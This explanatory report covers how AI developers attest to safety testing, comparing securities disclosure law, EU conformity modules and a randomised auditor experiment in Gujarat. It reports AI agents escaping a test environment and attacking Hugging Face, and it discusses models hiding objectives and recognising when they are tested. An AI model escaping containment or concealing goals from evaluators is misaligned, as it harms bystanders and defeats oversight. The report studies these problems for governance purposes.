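# Attesting and certifying that AI systems have been safety-tested before release or outside investment

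## What it means to attest that an AI system has been safety-tested

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them for dangerous behaviour, and other people increasingly want proof that they did. An attestation is a formal statement, by an identified party, that certain safety tests took place or that they had a certain result. A hospital might want one before it buys a system, a regulator before the system goes on sale, and an investor before investing. Whoever acts on the statement is called the relying party. The practice is much older than AI. Manufacturers declare that their toys and lifts meet a standard, and companies that sell shares publish documents for which they are legally liable. Attestation is awkward for AI because the system, its uses and the tests themselves keep changing after the attestation's date.

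Much of the vocabulary comes from the bodies that write industrial standards. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces their 2020 definition of attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A note adds that this assurance gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Any legal force has to come from another source, such as a contract or a statute.

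### The parts of an attestation

In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's own account of a model and the tests the developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, the model's safeguards, honesty and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its developers intend).

To use a document such as an Anthropic system card as an attestation, a reader needs to know who is making the claims, what they claim, on what evidence, to whom, as of what date, and what follows if the claims are false. The card includes the speaker, the claims and the date, but Anthropic's obligations if a reported result is wrong depend on law outside the document.

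European law puts most of the parts of an attestation in a single document. Under *Annex V* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring, must sign a declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the provider, who issues it on its sole responsibility, and identifies the system precisely enough for others to trace it. It also includes the claim that the system conforms to the Act, the standards behind that claim, any official outside body that took part, the date, and the signatory's name and function. It contains no test results. Under *Article 47*, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration, and must keep it available to the authorities for ten years. In 2026 the EU postponed the start of these high-risk duties.

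Descriptions of who is attesting need some care, because "independent" can mean different things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, classifies people by their interest in what is being assessed. A first party provides it or has a stake in it, a second party wants to use it or acts for those who do, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls therefore counts as a first party. So does an investor in the product, which matters when a large shareholder vouches for an AI company's tests.

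Readers most often have to take the evidence behind an attestation on trust. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it listed what it had relied on, so readers can at least see where its knowledge came from (METR, 2026). The list includes the report itself, the system card, outside research, METR's own measurements of the model and some preliminary results from unreleased evaluations. Anthropic also gave METR a version of the report containing five passages it had redacted from the public version.

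Not everyone who relies on an attestation sees the same information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, names users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable information. Under the proposal, a company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full audit report, while others might get a summary or a redacted version. Withholding secrets about weapons or security is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on the least detailed version.

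A pending lawsuit could show what happens when a developer makes a false statement about its safety testing. California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's software agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in such tests, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were getting out. The disputed assurance is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not what they found. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's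 spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

### Three claims that sound alike

The claims "we tested it", "we tested it well" and "it is safe" need quite different evidence, though they can look interchangeable in a press release.

ISO/IEC uses "verification" for confirming claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for confirming claims about an intended future use. A claim that a company ran a test is about the past, so it calls for verification, and logs, witnesses or signed records can settle it, at least in principle.

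A developer can be entirely truthful about its safety tests and still have used a poor method. Anthropic published a paper on this problem in November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its central line: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" ("eval" is short for evaluation). One of Anthropic's examples concerns conversations about suicide. If the test counts how often a model refuses to answer, a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score even though it abandons a person in crisis. Results can also depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic uses such scores to sell its models, so its doubts about them carry some weight.

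Even a good test may not support the conclusion that a company draws from it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results that often show their models doing well on dangerous tasks, and usually fail to explain why those results indicate safety. A developer can try to justify its conclusion with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that checking that a developer follows its safety case does not establish that the case is any good.

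A claim that an AI system is safe is incomplete without a stated use or point of comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of each. One claim is that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved enterprise environments, and the other is that it is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks. The comparative claim is easier to support, but it provides little assurance if the previous version was unsafe.

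Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before it took its present name in February 2025. It described independent evaluations as a "snapshot" and considered the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a stronger claim about hidden objectives in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and can put bounds on bias, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one under test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is therefore a problem for anyone who has to sign an attestation. Seth and Sankarapu would also like to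 examine the model's internal workings, but they concede that the techniques are not yet mature enough to establish on their own whether a model has a hidden objective.

### Two moments and four methods

People usually ask for an attestation when a developer releases an AI system to others or takes outside investment.

Release can happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research, use by its own staff, and use by outsiders, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A duty that begins only at public release comes too late for an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

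An investor funds a company and systems that do not exist yet, so test results for one current model cover a small part of what the investor is buying. Evidence about the developer's general conduct covers more. The sums are large. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

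Four methods are available at either moment, and nothing prevents a legislature or a buyer from combining them.

Self-certification is an attestation that the developer makes about its own system or conduct. Examples range from the strict European declaration to the looser system card. Standards writers dislike the term because they use "certification" to mean attestation by a third party. The *first-party attestation* entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the electrical standards body IEC, discourages "self-certification" as confusing and treats the supplier's statement as a "declaration". The method is quick and cheap, and the developer knows its system better than anyone, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer.

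A sophistication test is a rule that lightens the provider's duties if the recipient is considered able to assess the risk. American securities law has long had such rules for wealthy or expert investors. Brundage and colleagues mention a rough AI counterpart, in which developers offer systems with fewer guardrails only to certain customers. "Sophistication" here always refers to the recipient, not the AI. A coverage threshold instead decides who has duties by the size or power of the system, or the size of the developer, regardless of the recipient's expertise. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give two examples. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold for a "frontier model" is $10^{26}$.

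Disclosure-based liability makes the developer legally responsible for false, misleading or missing statements, whether or not the product needed approval. It doesn't require an official to decide that the system is safe. However, someone has to discover that a statement is false and prove it, usually after the harm has happened, and a sufficiently vague statement is hard to prove false.

Third-party verification is a check of the developer's claims or practices by an outside organisation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, for what it called "deep access" to its internal models and systems. Verification becomes certification when the outside organisation attests that a system or developer meets a stated standard. Requiring certification before release amounts to licensing,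 as the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), and some commenters feared that this would protect large incumbents from new competitors. A middle course is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to check developers against set safety aims. The obvious worry, reflected in the title of the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would hire the organisations that check them. Compulsory evaluation is rare for now. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample leaves out the United States and China, found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

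### How much an attestation should change a reader's mind

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 60% of developers test adequately and all of these attest. Suppose also that 80% of the others attest anyway. Write $T$ for "tested adequately" and $A$ for "attests". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)} = \frac{1 \times 0.6}{1 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.65.$$

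Suppose that 60 of 100 developers have tested their systems adequately and all 60 attest to it, as do 32 of the other 40. A customer who was 60% confident in a developer's testing before reading its attestation would be only 65% confident afterwards, because 60 of the 92 attestations are true. If penalties or checks cut the share of inadequate testers who attest from 80% to 10%, only 4 of them still attest, so 60 of 64 attestations are true and confidence rises to 94%. The gain comes entirely from fewer false attestations, since the adequate testers attest in both cases.

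Each of the four methods is useful only to the extent that it lowers $P(A \mid \text{not } T)$. Self-certification lowers it only to the extent that a named signatory fears being caught. Without that fear, it stays high because less cautious developers can make similar claims at lower expense, as Brundage and colleagues note. A sophistication test lowers it if the recipient can read the underlying results and walk away, because a false statement then gains the developer nothing. If the recipient is merely rich, the test may not lower it at all. Liability lowers it more when the penalty is larger and a false statement is easier to prove. Cryptographic signatures on test records could make proof easier, and *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI governance, claims that they make false statements provable where they would otherwise be merely disputable. An outside checker can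 stop a false attestation before anyone relies on it, provided that the checker is willing to give an unfavorable result to whoever is paying for the check.

Penalties can also deter honest developers from signing. If half of those who tested adequately decide that signing is too risky, 30 true attestations remain alongside the 4 false ones. Confidence in an attestation drops to 88%, and the 30 who didn't sign look the same as developers who didn't sign because their testing was inadequate.

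The 94% is also only confidence that the developer tested adequately, not that the system is safe. Seth and Sankarapu worry about a hidden objective, but a clean test record is equally likely whether or not the system has one. By Bayes' rule, the record should therefore leave the reader's belief about a hidden objective unchanged. Penalties for lying can't help with this, because the developer has reported the tests truthfully.

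### What changes after the date

Even a true and well-founded attestation describes a system on a certain day. Four things then move:

- The system. Developers update the model, connect it to web search or other software, or train it further for a particular field.
- The ways people use it. A company that bought a document summariser may later let it send emails and make payments.
- The surrounding world. Outsiders release new software for turning models into agents, or publish a way round a safeguard.
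- The power of the tests. Better methods bring out abilities that older tests missed, so an old result can lose its value while the model stays exactly as it was.

Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. A re-test trigger is a date or event after which an earlier result no longer counts and someone must test again.

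## 1933 to 2020: how securities law treats disclosure and sophisticated investors

American securities law has long had something like a re-test trigger. A company that sells shares to the public gives buyers a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. If sellers still use the prospectus more than nine months after the offering took effect, section 10 of the Securities Act of 1933 generally requires its information to be no more than sixteen months old. Securities law also has versions of all four methods: officers who vouch for their own company's reports, lighter rules for investors who can protect their own interests, liability for false statements, and outside auditors.

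### Liability for what a company publishes

Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 after the stock market crash of 1929. Before a public sale, a company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. SEC staff may ask for more detail, but they don't judge whether the shares are a good buy, so even a very bad company can sell shares if it describes itself accurately. The Act also forbids sellers to suggest that the staff have made such a judgment.

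According to McGraw Hill's *Selected Sections of Securities Act of 1933*, the company, its chief executive, its chief financial and accounting officers, and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. Under Section 11, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer can sue the signers if, when the statement took effect, any part of it misstated a material fact or omitted one that the law required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. Claims about safety tests in an AI developer's prospectus, such as Anthropic's, could easily be material.

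The buyer can sue the signatories, the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the issue) and any expert, such as an auditor, who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of the document. An AI evaluator might count as an expert if it consented to the use of its report in a prospectus.

The company has almost no defence once a buyer proves a material falsehood, even if the mistake was honest. Other defendants can plead due diligence by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements when the registration took effect. For passages that an expert certified, defendants other than that expert need only show that they had no reasonable ground for doubt. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), the underwriters' lawyers had questioned the company's managers but had not checked the answers against its records, and the court ruled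 that this was not enough. An underwriting bank that relied on an AI developer's description of its own tests could fail to establish the defence for the same reason.

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under a separate Act of 1934, covers far more statements. It applies to press releases and interviews as well as formal filings, and to private sales as well as public ones, but an investor who sues under it has much more to prove.

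| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Registration statement for a public offering | Any false or misleading statement in connection with buying or selling a security |
| Who can sue | Buyers of the registered shares | Buyers and sellers, as well as the SEC |
| Who is liable | Company, signatories, directors, underwriters, consenting experts | Whoever made the statement or took part in a fraudulent scheme |
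| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company; others must show reasonable care | Investor must prove intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Reliance | Usually no need to prove it | Investor must prove it, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| Cause of the loss | Defendant must prove that something else caused it | Investor must prove that the falsehood caused it |

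Developers may not avoid liability by wording a safety claim as an opinion, such as "we believe our testing is adequate". In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a model is safe without having run the relevant tests seems to be in a similar position.

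Silence carries less legal risk than a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court held that a pure omission, as opposed to a half-truth, does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. Section 11 covers pure omissions, but only of facts that a rule required the company to state. A developer can therefore be liable for saying nothing about safety tests only if a rule already required it to disclose them.

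### Officers who vouch for their own reports

Accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each sign a statement with every annual and quarterly report, certifying that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have evaluated them and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

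In the terms used here, what the Act calls a certification is self-certification. It is still more demanding than an AI system card, because a named person attests to both the figures and the process that produced them, and has to do so again three months later. Under section 906, knowingly signing a false version of a related certificate carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty. At larger companies, section 404 also requires an outside auditor to report on the controls. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from that audit in 2010, which in effect created a coverage threshold.

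Executives certify accounts only "to their knowledge", so one who certifies false accounts can argue that he didn't know they were false. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Act with certifying false accounts. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a later civil case, which required less proof, a judge ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

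### Investors who can fend for themselves

Issuers in the United States raise most new capital through offerings exempt from registration. The SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) estimates that these offerings raised about $2.7 trillion in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion from registered ones.

The 1933 Act exempts sales "not involving any public offering" but does not define the phrase, so the courts had to define it. In *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an animal feed company that had offered unregistered shares to what it called key employees. *Corporations*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, puts their number at about 500 out of 7,000. They included a stenographer and a bakeshop foreman. The Court found that nobody had shown that these employees had access to the kind of information that registration would have given them. The exemption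 covers people who can "fend for themselves", and the seller must prove that its buyers can. Executives might qualify, because their position gives them the information.

A seller could not easily predict what a court would make of its buyers. The SEC's Regulation D, which took effect in 1982, offered more certainty. Its Rule 501 lists the categories of "accredited investor", and Rule 506 exempts sales to them. There are now two versions:

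- Under Rule 506(b), the seller may not advertise. It may sell to any number of accredited investors and up to 35 others. The others must have enough financial knowledge and experience to evaluate the investment, alone or with an adviser, and the seller must give them specified information. It owes accredited investors no such package.
- Under Rule 506(c), which dates from 2013, the seller may advertise, but every buyer must be accredited and the seller must take reasonable steps to verify it. Tax forms, bank statements or a letter from the buyer's lawyer or accountant can be enough.

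If a company sells shares without registration or a valid exemption, the buyer can sue under section 12 (*15 USC 77l*) and get the money back. A seller may tell accredited investors less than it would tell the public, but Rule 10b-5 still prohibits lying to them.

Verification has become easier. In March 2025, SEC staff accepted that a minimum investment of $200,000 from an individual, with written assurances from the buyer, could be enough for verification under Rule 506(c). In July 2026, they issued further guidance on verifying a buyer in an offering related to a tokenised security (one recorded on a blockchain), according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases New CFI on Securities Act Rules* (2026).

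The SEC notes that investors need to pass these checks only at the time of investment. Someone who loses a fortune the following week can keep the shares but needs to qualify again before buying more. Checking only at purchase makes sense for shares, since the buyer has already taken the risk, but it would make less sense for access to an AI system, where the user takes new risks with every use.

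### A fixed line and a moving population

The 1982 rule accredited individuals with a net worth above $1 million or an annual income above $200,000. The SEC added a $300,000 joint-income test for couples in 1988, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). All three amounts are still in force.

An SEC staff review estimated that the number of households qualifying as accredited investors rose from 1.51 million in 1983, or 1.8% of the total, to 24.3 million in 2022, or 18.5%, according to a summary by Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog. If the thresholds don't change, the staff expect about 30% to qualify by 2032 and nearly half within twenty years of the review, as Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag on track to apply to half* reports.

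Inflation explains most of the growth in the share of households that qualify as accredited investors, because the thresholds were not indexed to it. Indexed thresholds would have reached $3,037,840 in net worth and $607,568 in individual income by 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023). Only 6.5% of households would then have qualified. The lack of indexing therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 16.7 percentage points of growth, though the share would have more than tripled even with indexing.

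Part of the remainder may reflect a change in what makes up net worth. In the early 1980s, many workers had pensions managed by their employers, and professionals made the investment decisions. Workers today more often have personal retirement accounts, which they have to manage themselves and which count towards the $1 million. A household can therefore exceed the threshold without anyone in it having learned about investing.

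In 2010 Congress ordered the SEC to exclude people's main homes from the net worth test and to review the definition of an accredited investor every four years. The SEC implemented the exclusion in *Net Worth Standard for Accredited Investors* (2011), but the reviews have not changed the dollar thresholds. In 2020 the SEC asked for comments on a one-time inflation adjustment, received mixed responses, and left the thresholds alone. Raising them would take investment opportunities away from some people who now qualify, and those people would probably object.

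Automatic indexing avoids this fight, and the SEC already uses it elsewhere. Investment advisers may charge performance fees to "qualified clients", whose net worth threshold rises with inflation and reached $2.7 million in June 2026. National Law Review's *Rethinking the 'Qualified Client' Standard* (2026) reports that the SEC now proposes to replace this test with the accredited investor definition. That would replace an indexed threshold with one that has been $1 million since 1982. Compute thresholds for AI models can also become outdated as computation gets cheaper.

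### Does the line find the right people?

Accredited investors seem to know somewhat more about investing than other investors. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 6,392 Americans, conducted for the SEC, that compared the two groups. Accredited investors correctly answered 5.9 of 11 questions about mutual funds, against 3.7 for the others, and 2.5 of 3 questions on basic financial literacy, against 2.1. These differences are real, but getting about half the mutual fund questions right is a weak reason to give someone less protection.

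Accredited investors were also more likely to say that somebody had persuaded them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return (16.6%, compared with 10.1%). Some of them may have been thinking of a safe savings product, and fraudsters have reason to target wealthy people. Carman and colleagues estimate that 12.6% of individuals are accredited. The 2022 estimate was higher, but it counted households and used a different survey, so the difference doesn't show that the share has fallen.

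The bigger weakness is that a wealthy stranger can qualify as an accredited investor today without seeing any information about the company, even though Ralston Purina lost its case because its employees lacked access to such information. In their 2023 review, SEC staff acknowledged that they did not know how often private investors receive the information they need, or whether richer ones have the bargaining power to ask for more. The SEC also conceded in its 2020 rule that smaller accredited investors may get the deals that better-informed investors have turned down. Similarly, a small company could buy an AI system that larger customers had rejected after examining the test results.

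The 2020 rule let people qualify as accredited investors through knowledge instead of money, starting with holders of three professional licences. Two commissioners dissented, complaining that the agency could not say with confidence how many private offerings took place (Financial Planning, *SEC opens gates to accredited investor status*). The SEC has since reported no evidence that the change harmed investors (National Law Review, *SEC Considers Expansions to the Definition of Accredited Investor*, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring if the market is as hard to observe as the dissenters claimed.

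On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on further credentials and on an exam open to any adult. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had asked in February why the rules should shut out a finance professor earning $100,000 while presuming that heirs are better qualified, as Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026) recounts. A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026) describes an exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions, modelled on an existing entry-level securities-industry test. NASAA, the state regulators' association, had already opposed using that entry-level test to qualify ordinary investors. A pass would last ten years, after which the investor would have to retake the exam. The income and wealth tests, which have no expiry date, would remain.

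In 2025, Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chairman, suggested a sliding scale instead of a single cutoff, as described in Mondaq's *SEC Acting Chair Remarks On Private Capital-Raising And Retail Access* (2025). People could put a larger share of their portfolio into private companies as the portfolio grew. For example, someone with under $100,000 in securities might be allowed to invest 5% of that amount in a year. Slightly misjudging where someone belongs on the scale would then matter little.

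In Britain, a "self-certified sophisticated investor" signs a statement that at least one of several descriptions applies to them, such as having made more than one investment in an unlisted company in the past two years, or having recently been a director of a company with a turnover of at least £1 million. They also accept that they could lose all the money they invest. For the next twelve months, a business can send them certain investment promotions without an authorised firm's approval, provided it reasonably believes they qualify.

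This is less likely to go out of date than a wealth test, but people can easily sign it without reading it. In January 2024 the government tightened the criteria, raising the turnover figure to £1.6 million and no longer letting people qualify through earlier investments. It reversed both changes within two months after complaints from start-ups and their investors, which suggests that a threshold is hard to update even when a government wants to.

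### When silence is bad news

The laws described so far require companies to disclose information. Two economics papers from 1981 explain why buyers might be able to get companies to disclose it without a legal requirement: Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the range but not who has which score. If nobody publishes, customers assume every developer has the average score of 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 publish. The average of the silent developers then falls to 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Customers can then infer that the one silent developer has a score of 20. Economists call this process unravelling.

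Unravelling depends on several conditions that may not hold for AI. The first is that developers can withhold results but cannot lie about them. If a developer can falsely claim a score of 100, unravelling fails. It therefore requires something like section 11 liability or an outside check, so voluntary disclosure is a poor argument for doing without either.

Publishing must also cost nothing. Let scores be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let publication cost a developer the equivalent of $c$ points, perhaps because the results expose trade secrets or help attackers. If every developer below some score $t$ stays silent, customers value the silent ones at $t/2$. A developer at exactly $t$ is indifferent when

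$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 2c.$$

A cost of 10 points thus keeps everyone below 20 silent.

Customers must know, too, that the developer has results to publish. Ronald Dye examined this condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 25 of 100 developers have run no tests and cannot prove it, and that their systems are as good on average as everyone else's. The other 75 have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 25 whose scores are below about 33 can hide among the untested, because the average of the silent group is

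$$\frac{25 \times 50 + 25 \times 16.7}{50} \approx 33.$$

More generally, if a share $q$ of developers is untested, the cutoff is $100\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$. Even if only 1% are untested, developers that score below about 9 can stay quiet. In Dye's model, firms lack information by chance, whereas an AI developer can choose not to run a test if it would rather not know the result.

Finally, customers have to notice when information is withheld and draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player decide whether to reveal a secret number to another, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Guessers overestimated hidden numbers, so the first player gained by hiding low ones. In 2000, Alan Mathios reported a similar result from American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels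 became compulsory, most of the fattiest salad dressings didn't carry them, and those dressings lost sales when the law required labels.

### People who bought nothing

Unravelling protects people who can refuse to buy. The accredited investor rules likewise assume that the person who takes the risk is the person who might lose. The SEC justifies lighter protection on the grounds that these investors can assess an opportunity or bear a loss, and an ordinary shareholder can lose no more than the shares cost. A bystander harmed by an AI system did not choose to take the risk. Hugging Face did not agree to OpenAI's test in July 2026, and the wealth of OpenAI's investors did not help it.

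The remedies also leave out people who did not trade the security. Section 11 gives a claim to people who acquired the security, and in *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975) the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to buyers and sellers. Someone injured by an AI system would have to sue under some other law, such as negligence or product liability, even if the developer's prospectus was false.

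Investors have a financial reason to protect bystanders, because harm to others can lead to lawsuits against the company, but only in proportion to what the company would have to pay. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and the company would pay a fifth of it. The expected harm is $100 million, but investors expect to pay only $20 million. A $50 million safeguard that removes the risk would therefore benefit society but lose money for the investors, even if they fully understood every test result.

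Securities law never fully solved this problem, even for securities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold complex mortgage investments privately to large institutions, which the rules treat as the most sophisticated buyers. One of these investments was Abacus, a Goldman Sachs product. The SEC accused Goldman of misleading investors in Abacus, and Goldman paid $550 million to settle in 2010. One of the buyers was IKB, a German bank that needed a rescue in 2007. German taxpayers, who had never been offered any of these investments, helped pay for it.

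The analogy therefore works best when the relying party is an investor who risks only its own money. It works less well for a hospital buying an AI system, because patients bear much of the risk, and even less well for a model that is good at hacking. Anyone expert enough to assess that model properly could also do a lot of damage with it, and an exam on the subject could not be used to distinguish security researchers from criminals.

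## 1980 to 2020: what product, aircraft and pollution checks showed about self-certification and paid inspectors

Product law often requires somebody to check a product before it goes on sale, because patients and bystanders can't protect themselves by reading a company's test results and declining to buy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces one tradition of such checks to 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. As the insurer, the association stood to lose money if it passed a bad boiler. Inspectors today often have a weaker reason to be strict, because the company they inspect chooses and pays them.

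### Who checks a product in Europe

European law lets many manufacturers declare their own products compliant and requires others to have theirs checked by an outside body. Since 1985, EU legislation has generally set broad safety requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Manufacturers put the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, which dates from 2000, explains the system. It is not legally binding, and it applies mainly to CE-marked goods such as machinery, toys, medical equipment and drones, according to ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022).

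The outsider is called a notified body. It is a testing or inspection organisation, often a private company, that a member state has assessed and notified to the Commission. The manufacturer picks one that is qualified for the product and pays its fees. An EU decision of 2008 sets out standard procedures, called modules, with letters from A to H. They differ a lot in how much the outsider does:

- Under module A, the manufacturer assesses the product, keeps a technical file and signs the declaration of conformity. No notified body takes part.
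- Under module B, a notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen, and issues a certificate. This covers only the design, so the manufacturer needs another module for production.
- Under module H, a notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design and production, instead of examining each product.

A notified body doesn't relieve the manufacturer of responsibility, because the manufacturer still has to sign the declaration.

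Manufacturers can choose only among the modules that the law for their type of product allows. The choice depends on how risky the product is and whether the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards, as CE Check's *Conformity assessment modules* explains. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Under the EU's 2009 toy safety directive, for example, a toymaker can use module A if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it has followed them. Otherwise a notified body has to examine the toy.

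This division is sensible. If a standard spells out the test, anyone can repeat it later and catch a false declaration. Without a standard, the manufacturer has to use its own judgment, so it makes sense for an outsider to review that judgment. By this logic, AI systems need outside inspection more than most products because the methods for testing them are so unsettled, but for the same reason an inspector would have little to inspect them against.

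Under European law, a modified product may need a new declaration. The 2022 edition of the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions, which Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) lists. The change must affect the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee. The hazard must be different or the risk greater. And someone must supply the modified product or, under some laws, put it into service. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* explains that whoever made the change then has the duties of a manufacturer, including a new assessment, new technical documentation and a new declaration.

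This rule requires a re-test after a particular event instead of on a set date, which suits software better. But an AI developer could weaken a similar rule by writing a first risk assessment so broad that it covers almost any later update.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Requiring an outside check achieves little if the checker isn't honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing how auditors get work and are paid would make them more honest, in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

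Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the regulator. The state's High Court, which created the system, had tried to limit conflicts of interest. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

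Despite these rules, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

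The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of a real audit and leave a modest profit.
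- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant and without warning. These "backchecks" typically took place about ten days after the audit visit.
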